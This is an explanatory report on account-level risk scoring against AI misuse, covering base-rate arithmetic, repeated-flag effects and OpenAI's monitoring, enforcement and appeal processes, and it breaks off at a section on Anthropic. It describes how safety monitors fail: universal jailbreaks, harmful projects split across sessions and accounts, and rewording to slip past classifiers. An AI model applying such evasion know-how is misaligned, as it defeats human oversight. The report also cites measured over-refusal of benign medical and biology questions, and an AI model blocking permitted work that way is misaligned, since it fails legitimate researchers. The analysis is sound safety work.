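# Account-level risk scoring for dangerous misuse of AI models

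## What an account risk score is, and why rare harms make it hard

An account risk score is a number or tier that estimates how likely it is that someone is using an account for harm, or how serious the misuse is. It draws on more than one message, unlike ordinary filtering, which judges individual requests. Developers of large AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use judgments of this kind to decide which customers to watch more closely, restrict, ban or, in rare cases, report to the police. OpenAI calls such measures actor-level enforcement, meaning action against an account or end user instead of a single response.

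The most important harms here are rare and severe, and the standard example is help with making a biological weapon. Developers worry about uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI model. But much of the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may both want to know how a virus spreads. A risk score therefore has to identify a few dangerous people among hundreds of millions of users, some of whom ask very similar questions for their work. Much of the difficulty comes from how rare the dangerous users are, and better software can reduce it but not remove it.

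### One message, one conversation, one account

Account risk scores are built from the output of classifiers, programs that assign a message, conversation or account to a category such as "possible biological misuse". A classifier that reads one message at a time is fast, and when it errs the user loses one answer, but it misses anything that only shows up across messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines when risk has accumulated across a conversation. Each turn (a user's message and the model's reply) gets a risk score based on that turn alone, and a filter steps in when the score passes a threshold. Risk has accumulated if the conversation as a whole breaks the rules, no single turn reaches the threshold, and a scorer that also reads the earlier turns would give a score above its own threshold. The last condition excludes cases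 where the harm is clear only in hindsight and nothing in the transcript could have revealed it.

Judging whole conversations helps, but it misses projects spread across many conversations, and developers expect the worst projects to run this way. OpenAI worked through possible misuse with biology and security experts and concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction with an AI system, according to Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. The company therefore looks for patterns of prolonged use instead of trying to stop every worrying question. It still reasons this way in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (a safety report that accompanies a model), which states that an attacker "would likely need repeated, tailored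 troubleshooting across multiple steps", implying that one harmful answer matters less than repeated help to the same customer.

There is some direct evidence that pooling helps. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) compared two detectors on 336 test scenarios. The one that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, and 96.2% of its alarms were correct. The one that pooled the evidence under a user ID caught 75.0% of attacks. The attacks concerned phishing and a crude incendiary weapon, so the size of the gain for biology is unknown.

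Accounts are hard to judge, though, because they don't always correspond to individual people. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, but it concedes in its own study that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. One account can also cover many people, as when a family shares a login or a start-up serves thousands of customers through one business account. Mistakes also do more harm when they affect a whole account. A wrongly blocked message is an irritation, but a wrongly banned scientist may lose months of stored work and a tool their job depends on. The scientist therefore has a far greater need for redress, meaning any way for a person to learn of, contest and reverse a decision about them.

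### Four rates and a formula

Four quantities determine how far anyone should trust a flag.

- The base rate, π, is the share of all accounts that are really dangerous, before any evidence about a particular one.
- Recall, R, is the share of truly dangerous cases that the system flags.
- The false positive rate, F, is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous.

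Precision is what a reviewer or a banned user cares about, and it follows from the other three:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The numerator is the dangerous accounts that the system flags. The denominator adds the harmless accounts that it flags by mistake. When π is tiny, there are so many harmless accounts that the mistaken flags outnumber the correct ones even if F is small.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on automated advice, uses the textbook example of breast cancer screening. Of the women screened, 1% have cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and gives a false positive for 10% of women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without it. So only 8 of the 107 women who test positive, about 7%, have cancer. Most people guess far higher, a mistake psychologists call base rate neglect,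 and an employee who opens a file marked "high risk" is prone to it too.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) rearranges the formula to show how well a flag would have to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. Recall divided by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a dangerous case is to be flagged than a harmless one. For a flag to be right at least half the time, that ratio must be at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. The required ratio is about 32 at a base rate of 3% and 99 at 1%. The tools Pollanen studies, which American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, have ratios of roughly 2 to 6.

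Pollanen also proves that rescaling a score cannot close this gap. A developer can adjust the scale until "12% risk" means 12 cases in 100 accounts, which makes the stated risk more accurate. But the accounts stay in the same order, so any cut-off, once converted to the new scale, still picks out the same people.

### A billion users, a hundred of them dangerous

Suppose that 100 out of a billion users are dangerous, and that a very good classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but the total number of users is realistic. OpenAI said in July that it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

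It flags 99 of the 100 dangerous users. It also flags about 1 million innocent ones. Precision is therefore about 1 in 10,000.

Perfect recall would catch only one more dangerous user. If there were 1,000 dangerous users instead of 100, precision would still be only about 1 in 1,000. For a flag to have even odds of being right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million, ten thousand times lower than the rate assumed here. In Pollanen's terms, the classifier has a likelihood ratio of 990 and would need about 10 million to reach even odds. Recall alone, such as the 94.8% that OpenAI reports for its biology monitoring on a test set it built for the purpose, is therefore little evidence that a flag is correct.

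A flag only opens an investigation, and a large company could pay to review a million accounts. At ten minutes each (another invented figure), the reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 80 years of full-time work for one person.

Accuracy is the harder part. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless accounts as dangerous, they would confirm 10,000 harmless accounts along with the 99 dangerous ones. For about half of the confirmed accounts to be dangerous, reviewers could wrongly confirm only about one harmless account in 10,000. They would also be reading the same transcripts as the classifier, so a harmless question that it flagged as weapons work may well look like weapons work to a tired reviewer too. A second review helps only to the extent that it adds new information, such as the user's employer, publication record or own explanation. Trusted access programmes, which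 give verified people or organisations wider use of sensitive capabilities, collect some of that information in advance.

### Why repeated flags help less than they seem to

An account score can use repetition, which a message filter can't. Anyone may trip a filter once by accident, but tripping it three times should be stronger evidence of misuse.

In theory, counting flags per account greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose each of the billion users has ten conversations and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. About 10 million ordinary users then get at least one flag, but only about 120 get three or more if the flags are independent of one another. If all 100 dangerous users also get at least three, nearly half of the accounts with three or more flags are dangerous.

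False flags on the same account are not independent. They occur because something in a person's writing resembles what a dangerous person might write, and the same person will be writing about the same things next week. If we add 100,000 biologists whose work sets off the classifier in 30% of their conversations, about 61,700 of them will get three or more flags in ten conversations. Only about one in 620 accounts with three or more flags is then dangerous.

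| Flags in ten conversations | Ordinary users (1 billion, 0.1% of conversations flagged) | Biologists (100,000, 30% of conversations flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | about 10 million | about 97,200 |
| At least three | about 120 | about 61,700 |
| At least five | fewer than one | about 15,000 |

A stricter rule that requires five flags catches almost no ordinary users but still catches about 15,000 biologists, so nearly everyone wrongly suspected is a biologist.

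A developer who checked only the overall false positive rate would miss this problem. In this example, the biologists are 0.01% of users and produce about 3% of the false flags, which raises the overall rate from 0.1% to only 0.103%. But they make up 99.8% of the innocent accounts with three flags.

The 30% guess can be compared with published test results. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) put standard medical questions to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model. They got no answer to 17.4% of MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, or to 20.0% of PubMedQA, which asks about the abstracts of published research. They also got no answer to 99.4% of RareBench, a set of rare-disease cases to diagnose. Two older Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 declined at most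 0.4% of any of these sets.

The blocks clustered by subject. On MedQA, 92.3% of the blocked questions were on basic science, compared with 45.1% of the questions the model answered. Those shares imply that about 30% of the basic-science questions were blocked. A medical student revising for the first part of the exam would have been blocked at about that rate, which happens to match the invented figure for the biologists.

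The pattern was stronger for rare diseases. Almost all cases involving inherited metabolic disorders of childhood were blocked, compared with a much smaller share of those involving adult autoimmune diseases. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the blocked cases more neutrally, 90.7% were still blocked. A blocked answer does not in itself count against an account, and Okonkwo and colleagues did not examine whether Anthropic treats it that way. But any score that counted blocks would rank a specialist in these metabolic disorders among the riskiest accounts, because their questions would nearly always be blocked.

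*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, found that refusals tracked the surface wording of a request more than the underlying biology. These refusals hindered legitimate research and varied widely between providers. Professionals may trigger them because they cannot easily avoid the terms of their field.

Repeated flags can also come from copies of the same text, in which case the later flags add little to the first. In chat logs with 1.5 million user turns, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) found that at least one detector of abusive or misusing language flagged 4.96% of turns and 6.82% of conversations. Of the flagged turns, 37.4% exactly duplicated an earlier flagged turn, in some cases because many users had pasted the same well-known template.

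A second detector does not automatically provide independent evidence either. A word list and a moderation model agreed only weakly in those logs (0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so counting anything flagged by either tool would mostly add one tool's errors to the other's. In an audit of the word list's "hate" category, 1.3% of the hits were correct.

Pollanen's theorem, originally about policing, concerns a tool that counts risk markers, such as past arrests, and flags anyone with enough of them. Two groups are equally dangerous, but the police watch one more closely, so its harmless members carry more markers. In Pollanen's illustration, there are ten markers and 3% of each group is dangerous. Each marker appears in 15% of the harmless members of the less-watched group and 35% of those in the more-watched group. The tool wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless people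 in the less-watched group and 14.8% in the more-watched group. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are dangerous, is 64% in the less-watched group and 11% in the more-watched group.

Counting more markers widens the gap between the two groups' false positive rates, and in the theorem their ratio grows exponentially. The proof assumes that dangerous people look the same in both groups. Pollanen finds that relaxing this assumption narrows the difference in precision only a little, from about sixfold to about fivefold. If the marker were "mentions a pathogen" instead of "past arrest", the closely watched group would be biologists.

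### Turning many signals into one score

A developer still has to choose how to boil a long history down to one number.

The simplest account score is the highest risk score of any of the account's conversations. This catches accounts with only one alarming conversation, but harmless use afterwards never lowers the score, and heavy users are more likely to be flagged by mistake. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per conversation and independent errors, someone who has had 1,000 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

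An average has the opposite fault, because it can hide a single dangerous message. One message with a risk of 0.9 among nine with a risk of 0 gives an average of only 0.09. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves that averages also fail to account for persistence. If every turn of a conversation scores 0.5, any weighted average of the turns is also 0.5, whether there are two turns or twenty. If the alarm threshold is 0.7, the conversation will never reach it, however long it continues at that level.

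Corll's alternative keeps the peak and adds to it:

score = peak + ρ × (share of turns with any match) + δ × (number of categories matched − 1) + bonuses

The peak is the highest score of any single turn. The constants ρ and δ are 0.45 and 0.15 by default, and the bonuses raise the total for steadily rising scores and near-identical retries. The total stays between 0 and 1, and the system blocks at 0.7. The turn scores come from a list of suspicious phrasings rather than an AI model, because Corll designed the formula for software that sits between an application and the model and has to decide in microseconds. The formula is meant to detect attempts to override a model's instructions, not biological misuse.

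Suppose a conversation has four turns that score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with matches in two different categories. Its total is the peak score of 0.5, plus 0.225 because half the turns match, plus 0.15 for the extra category. That comes to 0.875, and the system blocks the conversation. A weighted average that gives the last turn twice the weight of the first is 0.23. Four turns that each score 0.5 in a single category get a total of 0.95, while any average of them is 0.5. If the only match is a weak 0.3 in the last of four turns, the total is 0.41 and the conversation passes.

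Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. It caught 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and wrongly flagged 121 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.20%. Of the 655 cases it flagged, 534 were attacks, a precision of about 82%.

There are two reasons to discount this result a little. First, nearly all the harmless conversations were real ones from ChatGPT, but Corll assembled most of the attacks from a stock of known phrases, so their scores cluster in a way that scores for real misuse are unlikely to. Raising ρ from 0.375 to 0.400 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a whole class of these attacks scored 0.3 on every turn, and 0.3 plus 0.4 is exactly the threshold. Second, Corll reports tuning the constants on separate data, but the chart of that tuning shows the same 588 attacks, the same 10,066 harmless conversations and the same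 90.8% as the final test.

The larger reservation is the base rate. Attacks made up 5.5% of the test. If they were one conversation in a million, then at the same recall and false positive rate, only about 1 in 13,000 flagged conversations would be an attack. The formula also scores conversations, not accounts. At a false positive rate of 1.20%, a user with 100 harmless conversations would have a 70% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They aren't independent, because the 121 false alarms came from role-play, fiction with authority figures and talk about what AI systems can do, and people who write fiction tend to do it again.

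Accounts also last for years, so accidental flags accumulate unless old evidence counts for less. If the rule of three flags applied to thirty conversations instead of ten, the number of ordinary users who reach it would rise from about 120 to about 4,000, and nearly all of the 100,000 biologists would reach it too. The usual remedy is decay, which means that every week the system multiplies the old score by a factor below 1 and then adds the new evidence. With a factor of one half, a flag counts for 1 this week, ½ the next and ¼ the week after, so the effect of isolated accidental flags fades.

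Even if the score fades over time, it stays up while flags keep coming. At one flag a week, it settles at 2, so a biologist whose work triggers weekly flags would keep that score for as long as the job lasts. The score also can't fade very quickly if it is meant to detect a project that takes months.

Some designs use a trained model to combine the signals. Mishra and colleagues track how far a conversation has drifted from its opening topic, how much sensitive detail has built up, and whether the AI model is refusing less often than before. A simple weighted sum of these signals is easy to explain, but on their own benchmark it ranked conversations only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.60. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is chance.) A small neural network did much better, reaching 0.919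 on 972 conversations in which people had written the attacks, but its scores are much harder to explain to a user who asks why they lost their account.

The same researchers found a flaw in an older benchmark. Every attack in it had three user messages and every harmless conversation had one, so counting messages was enough to tell them apart perfectly. Similarly, an account score trained on carelessly collected data could end up identifying heavy users rather than dangerous ones.

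Isak and Dressman propose replacing the single score with a list of the harmful capabilities a user has obtained, counting each one once however often it recurs. They argue that nobody can tell in advance which piece of a person's history will matter, and that an averaged score hides the rare suspicious piece among ordinary use. A reviewer can check the list item by item. But entries are never removed, so a working chemist could accumulate many of them over a career. The comparison data came from public chat logs and failed attacks, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the system would treat professionals.

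### What tests can establish

Corll's 5.5% is low for this kind of research. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) looked at eleven evaluations of tools that detect AI agents under an outsider's control. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, depending on the evaluation, and no evaluation varied its own share.

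They then built their own detectors and did vary it. One detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about twelve false alarms for every real one. When they changed only how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. This is a measured example of the biologists' problem, at a base rate 20,000 times higher than one in a million.

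A developer that tries to measure its system on its own users needs ground truth, meaning later, reliable knowledge of whether a flagged case was really harmful. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1 in 10 million, it would have to check about 30 million harmless accounts and find no false flags. Recall is also hard to measure. If the developer knows of ten real cases and the system caught all ten, the true recall could still be as low as 74%. Terrorist screening has the same shortage of real attacks to learn from. Bans make the shortage worse because they leave the same record, a closed account and no attack, whether the ban stopped the user in time or the user would never have harmed anyone.

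## OpenAI's enforcement against accounts flagged for biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI does not publish the formula behind its account scores, but it has described the steps that lead from a suspicious message to a ban and has published test results for the software that carries out the first step. The fullest description is in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026).

A virologist who works on vaccines might have a legitimate reason to ask ChatGPT why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing, but OpenAI lists troubleshooting such experiments among the dual-use help it withholds from ordinary users.

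### From a flagged message to a flagged account

Two programs read the virologist's conversation. The first, a fast topical classifier, only decides whether the text concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. A hit from any topical classifier sends the conversation to the second program. For the two larger versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check is complete.

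The second program is a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to apply its safety rules. It decides which category of threat an answer belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI set out its biology categories in July 2025 in the system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. "Biological weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as hiding a DNA order from a supplier's safety screening. "High risk dual use biology" covers any help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is to make a vaccine. General explanations count as low risk. The virologist's question is probably high-risk dual use.

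OpenAI may block a single answer, but actor-level enforcement starts when the account as a whole reaches a risk threshold. The company may then send the account for a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. It uses "a variety of signals" but doesn't name them or give the thresholds. Disclosing the thresholds would help attackers stay below them. OpenAI may act against dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". Its example in biology is repeated attempts to get practical instructions that its rules forbid. Its examples in cybersecurity are repeated attempts to chain exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) and to hunt for flaws on a large scale.

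An honest virologist could easily produce such a pattern. Troubleshooting means asking a question, trying the answer, failing and coming back with a more specific question. A reviewer who sees only the transcript may find it hard to tell this from a novice's slow progress towards a weapon.

OpenAI can monitor a flagged account more closely, block more of its requests, prompt the user to apply for trusted access, or cut the account off from the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities. "In higher-concern cases" it can suspend or ban the account, and in extreme ones it may also tell the police. The choice depends on the product and the circumstances. OpenAI doesn't promise to try the milder measures first, so a user may be banned without warning.

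### Why OpenAI relies on friction

OpenAI's main worry in biology is that a model could help a novice obtain or make a known biological threat and use it. It also worries that a model could help experts work faster. For the 2025 system card, OpenAI and outside specialists mapped the stages and dozens of techniques by which an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. They then looked for critical steps, which are steps that an attacker can't skip, that different kinds of attackers all face, and that AI would play a central part in getting through. Failure at such a step would significantly slow an attacker or end the attempt.

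Since an attacker would need repeated help to get through such steps, OpenAI expects frequent refusals or bans to create "meaningful friction". It reasons similarly about cybersecurity, where it expects serious misuse to take dozens or hundreds of turns with an AI agent. If each turn requires a separate trick to get round the safeguards, the agent works less well and the effort required of the attacker rises quickly.

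The argument holds as long as the monitor's misses at each step are independent. At the 94.8% recall that OpenAI reports for its biology monitoring, an attacker who needs five dangerous answers would then get all five past the monitor about once in 2.6 million attempts. But if the attacker has found a phrasing that the monitor always misses, five answers are no harder to get than one.

Methods like this exist, at least in cybersecurity. They are called universal jailbreaks because they work on many different requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found some in every round of testing GPT-5.6's safeguards, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, and the institute expects to find more. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, since they could read the monitor's reasoning and see immediately which messages it had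 flagged.

Account-level enforcement is probably most useful while an attacker is still looking for a jailbreak. An outsider has to fail many times first, and those failures get the account flagged. Once the attacker has a working jailbreak, the account may draw no flags, because the jailbreak also evades the monitors. OpenAI tries to limit this by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers and later reviews, so that one jailbreak is less likely to defeat all of them.

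A banned attacker can also open another account. In 2025 OpenAI said it had measures against repeat offenders who use several accounts, but didn't describe them.

### Temporary checks on a whole account

Most flagged users will never hear from an investigator, but they may notice that ChatGPT has become slower. According to an OpenAI help page from June 2026, two things can trigger an additional safety check: the content of the current request or answer, and a high volume of recent biology or cybersecurity requests that OpenAI's software classifies as risky. In the second case, the checks may run on every request the account makes to Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. For example, a virologist who asked about cell cultures last week might wait longer for help with a cover letter.

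OpenAI wrote the page shortly before GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT. At the time, the checks applied only to Codex, its coding agent, and to its API, which other companies use to build on its models. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT and Codex would share the account-level checks after the ChatGPT release, so risky activity in one could slow down the other for the same person.

During a check, Codex users see a notice that begins "This request requires additional safety checks". If the answer passes, it appears. Otherwise, users see a message that the content can't be shown. The notice refers to the request even when the account's history triggered the check. Some older versions told users more directly that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible biological safety risk", which is more alarming but makes clear that the problem is cumulative.

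Users may also be able to retry with Luna, the smallest version of GPT-5.6, which doesn't use these additional checks. The ordinary two-stage monitor still covers Luna. A flagged user can therefore continue everyday work, but with a weaker model.

The checks end when recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria and the temporary period has run out. New risky requests can extend that period. As with the decaying score described earlier, the checks should end quickly for someone who asked about the subject for one afternoon, but a virologist who asks similar questions every week could face them for the whole project.

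### Blocking one user of a business customer

An API account can represent a whole company and all its customers, which makes a mistaken ban much more harmful. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* describes the procedure as of June 2026. OpenAI first sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the risky requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5.

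Suppose a tutoring company has 50,000 students and one of them keeps asking how to make a toxin. Without more information, OpenAI sees only that the company's account is sending dangerous requests, and it can either tolerate the requests or cut off all 50,000 students.

A safety identifier, a stable code that the company attaches to every request from the same student, avoids this choice. OpenAI advises companies to make the code by hashing an email address or internal user number, which converts it into a string of characters that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI can then recognise the student without learning their name, and can delay that student's answers while it runs additional checks. If it is highly confident that the student has broken its rules, it can block the identifier from its models without blocking other students.

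The scheme depends on the company's cooperation, because OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. They also don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so the company has to send the same identifier through each one. The company has a good reason to take part, because not sending identifiers puts its own access at risk.

Blocked students are in a much weaker position. They are customers of the tutoring company and may never have dealt with OpenAI. In June 2026 the guide stated that "OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes safety identifiers in almost the same terms as before and mentions no way to reverse a block. The tutoring company could give a wrongly blocked student a new code. But OpenAI asks its customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and warns that the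 whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations, a risk few companies would take for one student.

This is hard to defend. Some blocks will be mistaken even though OpenAI reserves them for high-confidence cases, and a way to correct mistakes matters more for a permanent block than for a temporary delay.

### What the monitor's figures measure

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI breaks the monitoring's recall down as follows:

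| Recall | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| On prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| On the model's answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |

The overall figures are higher than the others, presumably because the system can catch a case in either the user's prompt or the model's answer. If these two checks were independent and covered the same cases, overall recall would be about 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. The actual system misses about four times as many cases as that in both fields, plausibly because a prompt worded innocently enough to pass tends to get an answer that also looks innocent. As with repeated flags, checking similar evidence a second time adds less information than an independent check would.

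The test set mixes borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real use, cases that OpenAI's investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic examples of misuse that hasn't been seen in practice. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. Because OpenAI chose difficult examples, the system may do better on cruder attempts. It may do worse on misuse that nobody at the company has thought of, since the investigators and the writers of the synthetic examples couldn't have included it. For novel biological threats, which GPT-5.6 is not yet thought to be able to produce unaided, OpenAI reports an early recall of 93.5% on key prompts that testers wrote while attempting six stand-in tasks.

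More importantly, the table omits both precision and the false positive rate, so a flagged user can't tell how likely the flag is to be right. OpenAI also reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Without a false positive rate, readers can't tell how much of the increase comes from attackers and how much from security professionals.

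OpenAI had disclosed more a year earlier, for ChatGPT agent. It reported that the topical classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7% on text meant to represent real traffic. About a quarter of what the classifier passed on wasn't about biology, but this matters little because the only consequence is a second check. The reasoning monitor, which decides whether to block an answer, had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a set of difficult cases. About 35 of every 100 cases it flagged were false alarms.

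Converting these figures into a false positive rate requires knowing how many of the test cases were harmful, which OpenAI didn't report. If half were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. The rate for ordinary users would be far lower, because most people never write anything that resembles the test cases, many of which sat on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. For a virologist, who works on that border every day, the difficult test set may be a better guide to the false positive rate than an average over all users.

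In 2025, OpenAI said that it had prioritized high recall, accepting some loss of precision, and that its safeguards would sometimes prevent safe uses. This is reasonable for a filter that blocks a single answer, but less so for the first stage of a process that can end in a ban, unless later reviews remove nearly all of the mistakes. The enforcement sections of OpenAI's system cards give no accuracy figures for those reviews.

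### Tests with harmless questions

Outside testers have supplied some of the missing information. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, has a test called BioTIER that contains benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

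SecureBio repeated the test with GPT-6 Astra, the more powerful model OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI reports that, with its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the prompts SecureBio wanted it to refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Refusals here include soft ones, in which the model replies without really answering.

Astra therefore let through 17% of the high-risk prompts, compared with 34% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the benign ones, compared with about 1% for Sol. The likelihood ratio from the previous section is the refusal rate for high-risk prompts divided by the refusal rate for benign ones. It fell from about 66 for Sol to about 18 for Astra, so a refusal by Astra is weaker evidence that a prompt is high-risk. If one biology prompt in 1,000 were high-risk, about 6% of Sol's refusals would concern high-risk prompts, but only about 2% of Astra's.

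This may still be acceptable for a filter, because refusing a benign question does little harm and missing a weapons question might do much more. It becomes a problem if refusals count towards an account's risk score. SecureBio tested answers to prompts, not decisions about accounts, so its results don't show how many harmless users OpenAI flags. Its summary of the Sol test also gives no separate figure for dual-use prompts, which are the most relevant to the virologist.

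In OpenAI's own tests of its models without the monitors around them, the refusal rate on benign biology prompts varied widely between releases. GPT-5.4 refused about 30%, GPT-5.5 refused 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1%, and Astra refused 2%. If an account's risk score drew on refusals, a scientist's score could have changed a lot across these releases even if they kept asking the same questions.

The most recent test was of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio asked the model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused every time. With the classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas its predecessors had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that again refused them all. SecureBio notes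 that the model's own refusals matter as a second barrier because attackers might bypass the classifiers and OpenAI might disable them for trusted users. Account reviews are similarly limited because they can only follow up on activity that something has detected.

### Stricter treatment since GPT-6

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began to use its judgment of an account to change how the model itself behaves. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model would refuse a broader range of potentially risky cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, this stricter setting blocks most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that the standard rules allow. OpenAI also trained a similar setting for biology, which it can switch on in high-risk situations. Its monitors also consider more context when checking high-risk users for cyber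 abuse.

The wider context matters partly because an attacker can split a harmful project into pieces that look harmless when monitored separately. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

The stricter setting gives OpenAI an option between full access and a ban. A security researcher who is wrongly flagged keeps the account and can still use it for most things, but the setting restricts the work that led to the flag, which may be the researcher's job. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 0.977 out of 1 for safe behaviour under the stricter biology setting. It does not report how often the model refuses harmless questions under that setting, which would matter to a wrongly flagged user.

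Closer monitoring could also make a mistaken flag harder to reverse. Like the more heavily policed group in Pollanen's example, a wrongly flagged account could collect more flags simply because the monitors read more of its activity. OpenAI could guard against this by ignoring flags that only the closer monitoring would have found when it decides whether to lift the restrictions. Its public description doesn't cover this.

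Little else has changed. The passage on actor-level enforcement in the GPT-6 Astra card is nearly identical to the one for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI gave the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

### Contesting a flag

In both system cards, OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for a field full of dual-use work and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive uses. *Path to Astra* adds that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI's main remedy is trusted access, which does little for someone it has already flagged who doesn't qualify.

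OpenAI says on its June help page that a safety notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation of its rules. The notice comes from an automated system that errs on the side of caution, but its consequences begin immediately, before anyone has decided whether the user did something wrong.

The first of the page's three suggestions is to rewrite the request with a narrower scope. For biology, that means focusing on safety, prevention or analysis and leaving out unnecessary procedural details. This may help a student who included too much detail, but a virologist asking why an experiment is failing can't leave out the procedure. The advice is also in tension with the finding in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on the biology behind it. If rewording works, it also works for people with bad intentions. OpenAI does warn that rewording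 a request doesn't change whether it allows the request.

The second is to click the thumbs-down button under a response, if the button appears. The feedback helps OpenAI improve its systems but doesn't immediately remove the checks from the account.

The third option is to write to OpenAI's support staff if the system repeatedly blocks a request that is clearly benign or authorised. The user should include the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID if there is one, and a short description of the task without sensitive details. Of the three options, only this one lets the user ask a person at OpenAI to look at the individual case. On the page, OpenAI doesn't promise a reply within a certain time, an explanation or an independent second opinion.

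None of these steps lets a user appeal a ban. The help page covers only checks and blocked answers, and the enforcement sections of the two system cards mention suspensions and bans but don't explain how to contest them. OpenAI may handle such appeals under its general account rules.

OpenAI has suspended accounts by mistake, although the best-documented case may be unrelated to risk scores. In June 2026 the company wrote on X that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" and said it was restoring access and fixing the affected subscriptions and credits, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI suspends user accounts by mistake*. OpenAI didn't explain the issue or mention biology or cybersecurity in the post, so the incident isn't evidence of how often its misuse monitors misjudge accounts. It does show that OpenAI can reverse the suspension of an ordinary account, which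 it did not offer that month to people whose safety identifiers were blocked.

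## Anthropic's 0–100 score for banned accounts, and its biological cases

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has published a numerical risk score for accounts and explained the reasoning behind it. The score concerns cyberattacks, and the published results cover only accounts that Anthropic had already banned. For biology, the company has published individual cases in which it could not establish whether the users meant harm.

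### Why Anthropic adds its signals

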